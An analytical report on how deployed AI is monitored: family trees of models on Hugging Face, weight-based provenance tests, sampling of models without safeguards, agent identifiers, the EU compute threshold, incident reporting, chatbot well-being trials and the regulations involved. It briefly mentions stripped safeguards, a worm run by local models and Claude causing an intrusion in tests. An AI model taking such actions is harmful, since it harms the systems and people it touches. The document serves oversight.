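The largest public collection of models is on Hugging Face. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, counted 2,556,240 models there on 3 February 2026. By July there were 2.9 million, according to Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, which implies growth of roughly 2,000 a day. Wei and colleagues could find a recorded parent for 750,495 models, or 29%. After removing faulty links, they had a network of 685,139 models:

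| Kind of model | How someone made it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Without a recorded parent | 61,386 |
| Adapter | By training a small add-on to an unchanged model | 270,177 |
| Fine-tuned | By training the model's own parameters further | 243,502 |
| Quantized | By storing the parameters less precisely, to save memory | 124,908 |
| Merged | By combining the parameters of several models | 14,455 |

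(The groups add up to more than the network, presumably because some models belong to more than one.)

Most models have few or no recorded descendants, while a small number have very many. The largest connected group contains 43.7% of the network and spans more than one family, because a merged model links the families of all its parents. It includes base models as different as Google's BERT and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B.

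*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models and found lineages nearly 40 generations long. IBM's Granite 3.1 is more typical, with 146 recorded derivatives over five generations. Derivatives tend to be less thoroughly documented than their parents. A parent's model card, the page that describes a model, is on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards that contain a phrase such as "automatically generated".

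These family trees are incomplete because naming a parent is optional and nobody checks it. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) examined about 800,000 models, including a manual check of 500 cards, and estimated that only about a fifth of the models had a card that named the actual parent. Many other cards named only the original ancestor. Estimates of how many models have a card also differ. Laufer and colleagues found one for 67%, whereas *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that over 60% have none. The 2024 study supports the first figure, since it found no card for at least 36% of models and reached about 60% only by adding models whose cards had no useful information about their origin.

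### Testing whether one model derives from another

When there is no record of which model a copy came from, monitors can sometimes find out from its weights. Training starts from random numbers, and further training usually changes a finished model's parameters only slightly. A modified copy therefore has nearly the same numbers in the same places as its parent, while a model trained from scratch does not. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test statistically whether two models had independent starting points. The test still works after extensive further training, and a more robust version can identify individual parts of one model that came from another.

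To make such comparisons, Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model whose full size is about 15 gigabytes, which takes about two minutes. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, a compressed copy of the model Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. In a trial on 15 real models and 8 possible ancestors, the tool found all 13 true relationships and flagged none of the 107 unrelated pairs.

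That trial is too small to justify automatic accusations. By the rule of three, the false alarm rate could be almost 3%, and even a rate of 0.1% would produce 2,900 wrong attributions if the tool compared every model on Hugging Face with one unrelated ancestor. Accusations can also be hard to settle. In July 2025 an anonymous group suggested that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, because the two models scored 0.927 on a measure of similarity, while unrelated models scored 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied it, and no neutral party could rerun the analysis.

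If a company offers a model only as a hosted service, outsiders can't inspect its weights, but they can compare its answers with those of other models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that sends many random prompts to a suspect model and checks whether its outputs match the alleged parent's more often than unrelated models' outputs do. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a more exact test, but it requires the original developer's training data and either a lot of output from the suspect model or retraining several models.

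A developer can also hide an identifying mark in the weights before release, but Casper and colleagues report that compression, merging or further training can make current marks undetectable. Comparing weights cannot reveal distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers, because the new model may copy the behaviour without sharing any parameters. All of these tests require access to the suspect model or its answers, so they cannot find a copy that someone modifies and runs in private.

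### Other evidence about use

Ancestry does not show how many people use a model or what they do with it. Monitors have to piece this together from several sources:

| Source | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Fetches of a public file | What people do with the file, and copies they pass on |
| Hosting companies | Requests to models on their servers | Use on private machines |
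| Surveys | People and organisations that report using a model | Those who do not know which model they use, or will not say |
| Incident reports | Harms that someone noticed and reported | Unnoticed harms, and the total amount of use |

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, counting each user at most once a day per model. Of about 1.88 million models, 2,875 accounted for 49.6% of downloads, so monitors can learn about much of the use by testing a few thousand models.

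A single download may serve a million customers or none. Some software downloads old models automatically during testing, so for some analyses Longpre and colleagues count only downloads within a year of a model's creation. Three groups that mostly convert other developers' models into more convenient formats received over 22% of recent downloads, so monitors who look only under a model's original name will miss many users.

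Figures from hosts can be unrepresentative too. Longpre and colleagues considered using data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, but found that the data covered a limited range of models and users and was skewed towards models that are not available through other services. Surveys can reach companies that run models on their own machines, but an employee may not know which model is inside a product, and a fraudster will not answer. Incident reports may not identify the model either, because the victim of a fraud may see only a convincing email.

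Tse and colleagues suggest watching hosted models for clues about how people misuse downloaded ones. If people start using a hosted model for a new kind of fraud, others are probably trying the same with downloaded models. Monitors can learn about a type of misuse this way, but not how common it is.

### A sample of modified models

Tracking every copy is impossible, because people can copy a file without telling anyone. Testing every public model is more realistic. If a basic test takes an hour on a rented chip at $2, testing all 2.9 million would cost about $6 million, plus about $4,000 a day for new ones. The real cost would be higher, since large models need many chips, and Casper and colleagues point out that the variety of designs makes automated testing difficult. A sample is much cheaper and is enough to estimate a rate:

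1. The monitors list the public models and use derivation tests to fill in missing parents.
2. They divide the list into tiers by number of downloads, and sort each tier by family.
3. They draw models at regular intervals down each sorted list, giving each model a chance in proportion to its estimated use. Every heavily used family will then be in the sample.
4. They run the same tests on each model in the form that people download, including any compression.
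5. They weight each tier's result by its share of estimated use.

The tiers below follow Longpre and colleagues' figures, with invented test results:

| Tier | Models | Share of downloads | Models drawn | Share without working safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most downloaded | 2,875 | 49.6% | 400 | 5% |
| Others with at least 200 downloads | About 848,000 | 48.0% | 400 | 12% |
| The rest | About 1.03 million | 2.4% | 200 | 30% |

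An estimated 9% of downloads are of models without working safeguards (0.496 × 5% + 0.480 × 12% + 0.024 × 30%), with a margin of error of about ±2 percentage points. A simple random sample of models would have been wasteful, because more than half of it would have come from the bottom tier, which hardly anyone downloads.

The larger uncertainty is whether downloads reflect use. If people use models without safeguards three times as much per download as other models, the models without safeguards account for 23% of use instead of 9%. Monitors can calculate this share under several such assumptions and publish the range. Private copies widen the range. If public models account for 80% of all use, the true share could be between 7% and 27% under the coverage formula, even if downloads reflect public use perfectly.

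*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) is a small precedent for testing models by lineage. The researchers ranked small open models by number of derivatives, typically chose three or four derivatives of each, and kept two families, of nine and five models, for testing. They deliberately picked a varied set, including some intentionally unsafe models, so their results cannot show how common unsafe derivatives are.

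A sample of 1,000 models would almost certainly miss a particular malicious model with 300 downloads. To find such a model, monitors need to use tips and complaints, or search for publishers who advertise that they have removed the safeguards.

### Identifiers for running agents

Another approach is to label agents while they run. Chan and colleagues propose an identifier for each instance, which they think would be most useful for agents that make payments or contact people. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an earlier paper on the idea, describes identifiers that link an action to the agent, its user, its developer and the company that deployed it. A bank that received a suspicious payment order could then find out whom to contact. Governments could also count how often agents, including those built on modified models, act in high-risk settings.

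Tracking instances by identifier depends on the deploying company attaching one. A person who runs an open-weight model at home is their own deployer and can leave it off. They could also copy someone else's identifier, although *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes using cryptography to prevent this. The paper does not settle how to make people use identifiers, but suggests that businesses might require them from the agents they deal with.

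A bank could refuse any agent without an identifier, which would give honest users a good reason to have one. But it can only refuse agents it recognises as agents, and one that logs in with a customer's password may look like the customer. So identifiers would make it easier to investigate mistakes by legitimate agents, but most deliberate misuse would come from agents without them.

### When a modifier becomes a provider under EU law

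The EU's AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If they cannot find out or estimate the original amount, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original is a model with systemic risk under the Act. The threshold is indicative, and the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

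Under this rule, someone who spends $300 on removing the safeguards from a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train would fall far short of becoming a provider. The threshold for that model is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At $2 an hour, $300 rents a chip for 150 hours. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second completes about 2 × 10²⁰ in that time, or roughly 1/15,000 of the threshold. A company that spent $5 million on teaching the same model better Finnish would pass the threshold, even if the result were no more dangerous than the original.

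Merging models requires no training, so under this test it could never make anyone a provider, however much it changed a model's behaviour. The amount of computing also doesn't reflect how many people a modification will affect. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary users don't need the skill to remove safeguards themselves if a more capable team publishes an altered model for download.

The rule does have practical advantages. Modifiers can tell in advance whether it applies to them, and it spares hundreds of thousands of hobbyists from paperwork about harmless changes. A rule based on effects would require someone to test each modified model first. One compromise would require tests only once a modified model passes a certain number of downloads. But someone who strips safeguards on purpose could publish anonymously and ignore either rule.

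### Outside reports and outside scrutiny

New York's RAISE Act regulates developers of the most advanced models. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a requirement for these developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of identifying them. But the developer of an open-weight model may never learn of an incident.

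In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) therefore call for independent incident reporting that covers the whole supply chain, including hosts and the companies that deploy a model. They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that open models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. If someone released such a worm, the owners of infected computers would probably notice it long before the model's developer did.

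Matias and Zhang also argue that thresholds based on training costs overlook agents, whose risk depends on their autonomy, their tools and where people use them. They believe the Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and they want reporting to be cheaper, with common standards and rules on conflicts of interest. These changes would help investigators discover new kinds of harm but not measure how common a harm is, because criminals won't report themselves and many victims can't tell which model was involved.

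Open weights also help with monitoring because many outsiders can examine the model. Tse and colleagues list researchers, regulators and civil society groups among those who can look for flaws and check a developer's claims. Outsiders can study the model's internal activity, which most hosted services do not expose. They can also repeat a test years later on the same file, so premise 3 holds for as long as they keep that file.

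Researchers are much more likely to examine a famous base model than a derivative several generations down. They also have less information to work with than before. Models with openly available training data accounted for 79% of downloads in 2022 but only about 39% in 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues. Even a thorough examination of the weights can't reveal whether someone is already using a copy for fraud, only what the model can do, so incident reports are still necessary for models that anyone can inspect.

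## Effects that records do not show

Premise 5, that the record shows the effect, often fails when people ask a chatbot for advice, because the transcript ends when they close the chat. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes and asked them two to three weeks later what they had done. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. The transcripts looked safe, since only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages contained potentially harmful advice, and the researchers' software blocked those before anyone saw them. But only the follow-up could show whether people had acted on the advice and how they felt afterwards. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, including 62% of those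 with the most severe problems, but the group felt no better than the people who had talked about hobbies.

### Three kinds of effect that transcripts miss

Some effects appear only after the conversation. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment in which the university's psychology researchers randomly assigned 296 new university students to text a student they didn't know, chat with a supportive chatbot or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Students felt less bad after talking to the chatbot than after writing in the journal, but on day 15 only those who had texted another student were less lonely. A monitor who judged the chatbot by people's mood after each chat would have wrongly concluded that it also reduced loneliness.

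Other effects fall on people who never use the system. If a man asks a chatbot whether to leave his wife, the transcript contains his account of the marriage and the chatbot's reply, and his wife may never know it exists. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied 992 people who sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. They write that effects outside the conversation, such as those on users' relationships, "remain largely unexamined". Their questionnaires went only to the users, not to their partners or friends.

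Other effects cannot be seen in any single case. Suppose recruitment software invites 30% of 5,000 male applicants to an interview, but only 27% of 5,000 equally qualified women. About 150 women miss an interview because of the difference, yet each rejection looks reasonable on its own, and no rejected woman can tell whether she is one of the 150. Rao and colleagues report the same worry about incident databases, which have no obvious place to record a harm that thousands of people share but no individual notices.

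Better logs could reveal the bias in the recruitment software if they included each applicant's sex, but they would not show the students' loneliness or the effect on the man's marriage. Somebody has to collect information about those effects outside the system, mainly through incident reports, panels, randomised trials and registries.

### Incident reports

An incident report describes one event in which a system caused harm or nearly did. The people affected can often report things that no automated check would find. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting systems partly because even a perfectly designed safety policy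 cannot prevent every serious harm.

But reports supply cases without a denominator. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = uses × rate of harm × share of harms reported

A count of reported incidents cannot by itself show whether use, the rate of incidents per use, or the share of incidents reported has changed. TIME reporter Booth (2026) writes that incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection, rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. The total for the first ten months of 2025 was already higher than for all of 2024. AI might have become more dangerous, but use was also growing quickly. Messages to ChatGPT rose almost sixfold in the year to June 2025. If reported incidents involving ChatGPT had doubled over that year, and the share of incidents reported had stayed the same, the rate of incidents per message would have fallen by about two-thirds.

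The share of harms that people report is usually unknown, and it varies greatly with the type of harm. Most entries in public databases start as news stories. Suppose journalists cover half of all deaths linked to chatbots but one in a million wrongly refused refunds. If there were 20 deaths and a million refusals, the database would contain ten deaths and one refusal.

Our World in Data warns that the AI Incident Database probably undercounts incidents, especially in regions with less media coverage. The database itself lists political bias, conflicts of interest and readers' tastes among the influences on what news outlets report. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, note recent criticism that its reliance on the media limits what people can learn from it.

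News coverage also makes trends hard to interpret. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts news reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. A surge in stories about deepfakes therefore lowers the share for privacy, even if privacy incidents are just as common as before.

The AI Incident Database was inspired by aviation, where reports are more useful because pilots and controllers routinely report near misses and the authorities know how many flights there were. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for reporting near misses in AI. There is also no agreed way to count incidents. If one fault makes a customer-service assistant reveal 1,000 addresses, that could be one incident or 1,000.

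For these reasons, nobody should use a count of reports to compare two chatbots, or one year with another, though a single report is still just as valuable to the developer who has to fix the fault.

### Panels of people followed over time

A panel is a group of people whom researchers question repeatedly. Because the researchers know how many people they asked, they can calculate what share report an effect. Repeated questioning can also show which change came first.

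*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. According to PsyPost, between 26% and 30% of them used chatbots for social purposes at any given time. People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated afterwards. A single survey would have shown only that isolation and chatbot use went together. The researchers adjusted for events such as a breakup or a move, but something they didn't ask about might lead to both, so the study cannot prove that chatbots cause isolation.

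People also drop out of studies. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers AI companions, and tried to survey them again about a year later, but only 439 answered. The study found that sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being. It used a statistical correction for the people who had left, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why people leave. Suppose 10% of the 439 had developed a serious problem. If none of the missing people had, the share for the whole group would be about 4%, and if all of them had, it would be 67%. The true share is very unlikely to be near either extreme, but people whose lives are falling apart may well be less likely to answer a survey.

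### The OpenAI and MIT trial

A randomised trial assigns people to treatments by chance, so each group starts with a similar number of lonely people. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the first large trials of chatbots and well-being, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one of three tasks (personal conversations, non-personal ones or any topic). The nine resulting groups had about 109 people each, and participants sent more than 300,000 messages in total. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as compulsive use.

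The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported small differences between the groups, such as slightly less loneliness with voice than with text. A later revision reports no significant effect of any assigned condition. The earlier comparisons adjusted for how long people used the chatbot, but this depended partly on which version of the chatbot they were given. People spent 4.4 minutes a day on text and 6.2 minutes on the expressive voice. Adjusting for something the treatment changes can produce a difference where there is no effect.

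People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and socialising less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so long conversations may have made them lonelier, or people who were having a bad month may have talked for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly across the groups, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

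OpenAI combined the trial with an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that emotional conversations were rare and that a small group of heavy users had many of them. It warns that averages may hide effects on such a group. Suppose a chatbot makes 1% of its users lonelier by one standard deviation, a large change, and does not affect the rest. Average loneliness rises by 0.01 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 157,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

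### A larger French trial

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. They compared this group with the other half, who carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports 12,365 participants, more than 12 times as many as in the OpenAI and MIT trial.

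The people assigned to talk to AI became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the control group. They also ate more dinners alone. Yet they rated the conversations as pleasant on average, so thumbs-up ratings would probably have been misleading here too. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations might reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving people less inclined to go out or call somebody.

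*Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), a research plan, relies on two surveys about 28 days apart. They ask about mood and about facts such as how many meals participants ate alone and how many times they met friends in the past week. The researchers never see a conversation, which protects privacy very well but means that nobody can check what the chatbots said or whether a particular kind of reply caused any harm.

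Size was important. With n people in each of two groups, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about

2.8 × √(2/n)

standard deviations. The French plan assumed 4,000 people per group at the end, which gives 0.06. Each version of ChatGPT in the OpenAI and MIT trial had about 327 users, which gives 0.22. (Allowing for people's starting scores improves both figures.) Its failure to find a difference between voice and text is therefore compatible with a modest effect. The two trials also asked different questions, because Fang and colleagues compared kinds of chatbot use while Fréget and colleagues tested whether daily personal conversations were better than people's usual habits.

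The French result is good evidence that telling ordinary adults to confide in a chatbot every day does not make them less lonely. It is weaker evidence about people who seek out a chatbot themselves, and it does not apply to every product. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, an app designed to improve well-being, on 486 students. After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive emotions than those on a waiting list, by 0.33 standard deviations. Part of that difference may come from the waiting group's disappointment at having to wait.

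The same model can affect people differently after a small change in manner. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered one model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder, and had 2,028 UK adults talk to one of the versions every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, so a one-day trial would have favoured them, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Over the same period, users became sadder about the conversations ending, especially with the warm versions, and their psychological health showed no discernible benefit.

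Trials are poor at finding rare harms. If 6,000 people use a chatbot for a month and none becomes psychotic, then by the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 2,000. That would be 400,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025. Researchers also cannot ethically expose people to a serious danger to study its effects, but they can use invented cases. The Oxford Internet Institute describes a randomised trial in which nearly 1,300 people read medical scenarios and had to decide what was wrong and what to do. Such a trial can measure people's decisions, but not their health.

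### Registries

A registry lists everyone who has received a treatment and records what happens to them. Britain's National Joint Registry, for example, aims to include every hip replacement in the countries it covers, and any later operation to replace the artificial joint. By 2010 its data showed that about one in eight hips of one model, the ASR, had needed replacing within five years, a far higher rate than for most other models. The manufacturer recalled the ASR that August, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide.

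The registry could show that ASR hips failed unusually often because it also counted the hips that worked. An incident database could have collected hundreds of reports of failed ASR hips without showing this. The registry also didn't depend on patients returning questionnaires, since a second operation generates its own record.

Surgeons do not choose hip implants at random, so patients with one type may be younger or more active than patients with another. A registry also records only the outcomes that its designers thought of. For AI, the greater difficulty is usually listing the people affected. Many people who receive an AI-written letter do not know that AI wrote it, whereas a surgeon knows which patients received an implant.

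### When people act on a prediction

Even complete data on outcomes can mislead if people change what they do because of the system. Suppose a hospital tool warns that 100 patients will need intensive care within a day, and 40 of them would without the warning. Doctors respond quickly, and half of the 40 recover on the ward. Because of their treatment, the records show the tool was right 20% of the time instead of 40%. A new version trained on these records may learn that such patients are in little danger and stop warning about them.

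The opposite error is more disturbing. Suppose a tool predicts that 100 patients with severe brain injuries will die, but 30 would survive with full treatment. If doctors believe the tool and withdraw treatment from all 100, all the patients die and the tool appears perfect. Reading more records would only make the predictions look more reliable, because no record shows what would have happened with treatment.

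A hospital can solve the first problem by having the tool make a prediction for every patient but hide its warnings for a random group. The hospital can then use the hidden predictions to measure the tool's accuracy, and compare the two groups to see whether the warnings help. To detect a fall from 40% to 20%, it would need about 80 high-risk patients in each group. Hiding warnings is defensible only while doctors don't know whether the warnings help. Running a tool silently does not solve the problem if doctors are acting on something else. For example, while Epic's old sepsis model ran silently, alerts from the new model could still change what happened to the same patients.

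Hiding the tool's predictions about the brain-injured patients would also help, because their doctors would then decide without it. But if doctors still withdrew treatment, hiding the predictions would not show how many of those patients could have survived with continued treatment.

### How other fields choose

Regulators of drugs, implants, gene therapies and automated cars have faced the choice between sampling and following every case for longer than regulators of chatbots. They have reached different answers:

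| Field | What they count | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Reported side effects, plus rates of illness in the health records of large populations | Too many users to follow individually, and hospitals already record most serious outcomes |
| Some implants | Every device and the patient who has it | A defect can kill years later, and doctors can warn or operate on the patient |
| Some gene therapies | Cancers and other delayed effects in each trial participant, for up to 15 years | The change to the patient's DNA is permanent |
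| Automated driving | Specified crashes shortly after the system was in use | One crash can expose a fault in every car with the same software |

In the United States, doctors and patients can report a suspected side effect to the FDA voluntarily, while drug companies must pass on the reports they receive. Many side effects are never reported. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. The FDA therefore also uses a network called Sentinel, which analyses insurance claims and medical records covering many millions of people. Insurers and health systems keep their own data, run the FDA's query on it and normally send back only summary results.

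The blood thinner dabigatran shows why the FDA needs both reports of harm and data on how many patients take a drug. After approving dabigatran in 2010, the agency received many reports of serious bleeding, but it couldn't tell from them whether bleeding was more common than with warfarin, the older alternative. In 2012 it used insurance and health records to compare new users of the two drugs and found that bleeding was no more common with dabigatran. Doctors had probably been more likely to report bleeding with an unfamiliar drug. A larger FDA study in 2014, of more than 134,000 older patients, found that those taking dabigatran had fewer strokes and less bleeding in the brain than those taking warfarin, but more bleeding in the stomach and intestines.

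Sentinel works because the same insurer pays for the drug and for the hospital stay. Almost nothing comparable exists for chatbots. A hospital's records may show that a patient attempted suicide, but they rarely show which chatbot the patient had been using, and the chatbot's developer does not see the hospital's records.

The FDA orders manufacturers of certain implants, such as pacemakers and some heart valves, to track each device to the patient. If the agency asks, the manufacturer has ten working days to report who has one, although patients may refuse to take part. One precedent was the Björk-Shiley heart valve, which surgeons implanted in about 86,000 people from 1979. In a small share of patients, a metal strut broke, often fatally. Sampling could have estimated how often this happened, but it would not have identified all the patients who needed a warning. Tracking can identify patients,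 but it does not measure how well the device works. Registries are used for that.

Gene therapies that insert material into a patient's DNA can cause cancer years later. In trials of one such therapy, for a rare brain disease in boys, 7 of 67 patients developed blood cancer between 14 and 92 months after treatment, so a one-year follow-up would have missed every case. FDA guidance therefore recommends following trial participants for up to 15 years after this kind of treatment. Even for these therapies, the agency may require follow-up of a large group rather than every patient once the product is on the market. It required the maker of Yescarta, a cancer treatment made from a patient's own genetically altered cells, to follow 1,500 recipients for 15 years.

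Automated driving is the closest parallel to other AI systems, because companies update the software and run copies of it in every car. Since 2021 the US road safety agency NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes, such as those that kill someone or injure a pedestrian, if an automated system was in use at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies don't have to report their mileage, so researchers can't calculate crash rates from these reports alone, just as they can't calculate incident rates from an AI incident database. Some companies, including Waymo, publish their mileage, so researchers can calculate rates for them. Cars that automatically send data to their maker also produce more reports than cars that don't, whether or not they are more dangerous.

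One crash can justify a repair even when the rate of such crashes is unknown. In October 2023, a car operated by the company Cruise struck a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had thrown her into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. A random sample of trips would almost certainly have missed it. Cruise updated the software in all 950 of its cars in November.

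### When to follow every case

Five conditions make it worthwhile to follow every case: severe harm, a long delay before it appears, irreversible damage, a small number of people and a way to help them. Severity alone is not enough, since many ordinary drugs can kill and regulators do not follow everyone who takes them. A delay matters because people move, change their names and forget what they received, so they may be impossible to find later unless someone kept a list from the start. Early detection is worth more when the harm is irreversible.

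Following a small sample keeps the cost down. If staying in touch with one person costs $200 a year, following 1,500 people would cost $300,000 a year, or $4.5 million over 15 years. Following all ten million of the customer-service assistant's account holders would cost $2 billion a year.

Tracking every recipient of a product is useful mainly when the company can do something for them. Otherwise it produces little except knowledge, which a sample can usually supply at lower cost. A list of pacemaker patients is useful because surgeons can replace a faulty pacemaker. Doctors can't remove a gene therapy, but they can test its recipients regularly and treat a cancer early.

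The conditions point in different directions for a chatbot, a hospital triage tool (which ranks patients by urgency) and an autonomous agent:

| Condition | General chatbot | Hospital triage tool | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Usually low, occasionally fatal | Often high | Depends on what it may do |
| Delay | Minutes to years | Mostly hours or days | Seconds to months |
| Irreversibility | Varies | High if treatment comes too late | High for payments, deletions and break-ins |
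| Numbers | Hundreds of millions of people | Thousands of patients a year at each hospital | Many actions, few of them serious |
| Power to recall | Can change the model, but not withdraw advice | Can call a patient back | Can stop the agent and warn those affected |

Following every user is a poor way to monitor a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. It would be very expensive and would require the company to link people's most private conversations to information about their health and relationships for years. Panels and trials with a few thousand volunteers can measure common effects such as loneliness. Deaths and psychotic episodes are too rare for this, so investigators should examine every such case they learn of. They will still miss some, and they will not be able to calculate a rate from the cases they find.

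The hospital should follow every patient the triage tool assesses, mainly because it already does. Suppose the tool rates 30,000 patients a year as not urgent, and 30 of them die or need intensive care within three days. A search of the hospital's records would find all 30 except those who went elsewhere, and doctors could read 30 files in a few days. A random 1% sample would have a 26% chance of including at least one. Doctors would still have to judge whether each patient would have got worse anyway, so the search works best alongside a trial of the tool.

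For an autonomous agent, the unit to monitor is different: the individual action. Suppose a company's agent takes a million actions a month, most of them harmless steps such as opening a file, but 2,000 are payments, deletions or messages to outsiders. The company can record each of the 2,000 and whom it affected, then check later whether the supplier was real or whether anyone needed the deleted data. It can sample the rest. The company must decide in advance which actions are serious, and it will get some of those decisions wrong. Publishing a software package might look routine, but Claude caused one of the intrusions in Anthropic's tests by doing so. The company therefore needs to keep the routine logs for a while too. OpenAI could notify more than 100 organisations about its agents' behaviour only because it still had records of where the agents had been.

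## What regulators require

Most rules on AI monitoring require companies to keep complete records and to report every serious incident they know about. Someone has to search the records to find incidents, but the rules mostly let the company choose how much to check, so a company could keep every log and never look at one.

| Rule | What must be complete | What the company may choose | Status in December 2026 |
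|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs, and reports of every serious incident | Which logs to examine, and whether to sample them | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Reports of every serious incident | How to look for incidents | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Reports of every "critical safety incident" that the developer discovers | How to look for incidents | In force since January 2026 |
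| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | The same | The same | In force from the start of 2027 |
| White House demand | Reports of incidents involving a company's models | How to look for incidents | Announced in October 2026, without stated penalties |
| Practices from NIST and two security agencies | Tamper-resistant logs and a reconstruction of each incident | Whether to follow the practices at all | Voluntary, published in October 2026 |

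### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act's most detailed monitoring duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or ranks emergency patients by urgency. The customer-service assistant would not normally count as high-risk.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The provider (usually the developer) and the organisation that uses the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The logs must help people spot risks and follow how the system is working, but they don't generally have to contain every word of every exchange. Six months may be too short, since Anthropic's earliest known intrusion went unnoticed for about seven.

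Article 72 also requires the provider to have a post-market monitoring plan and to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as people use it. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risks. The article does not rule out sampling, but the Act sets no minimum coverage or sensitivity. A provider that reads 50 random logs a year could argue that this is proportionate, and an authority would have to decide whether it is.

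Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to report each serious incident to a national authority within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

Under the EU AI Act, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

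A provider needs statistics even to meet a duty that concerns single incidents, because breaches of fundamental rights can be impossible to find by reading logs one at a time. In the earlier example, the provider of the biased recruitment software could discover the bias only by comparing men's and women's invitation rates. It would need about 3,500 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 30% and 27%. According to the law firm Hunton, the European Commission's draft guidance also lists a significant drop in accuracy as a possible incident or malfunction, and that too is a change in a rate.

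These duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own EU safety laws. Articles 72 and 73 apply only to high-risk systems, so in practice they are delayed too.

### General-purpose models in the EU

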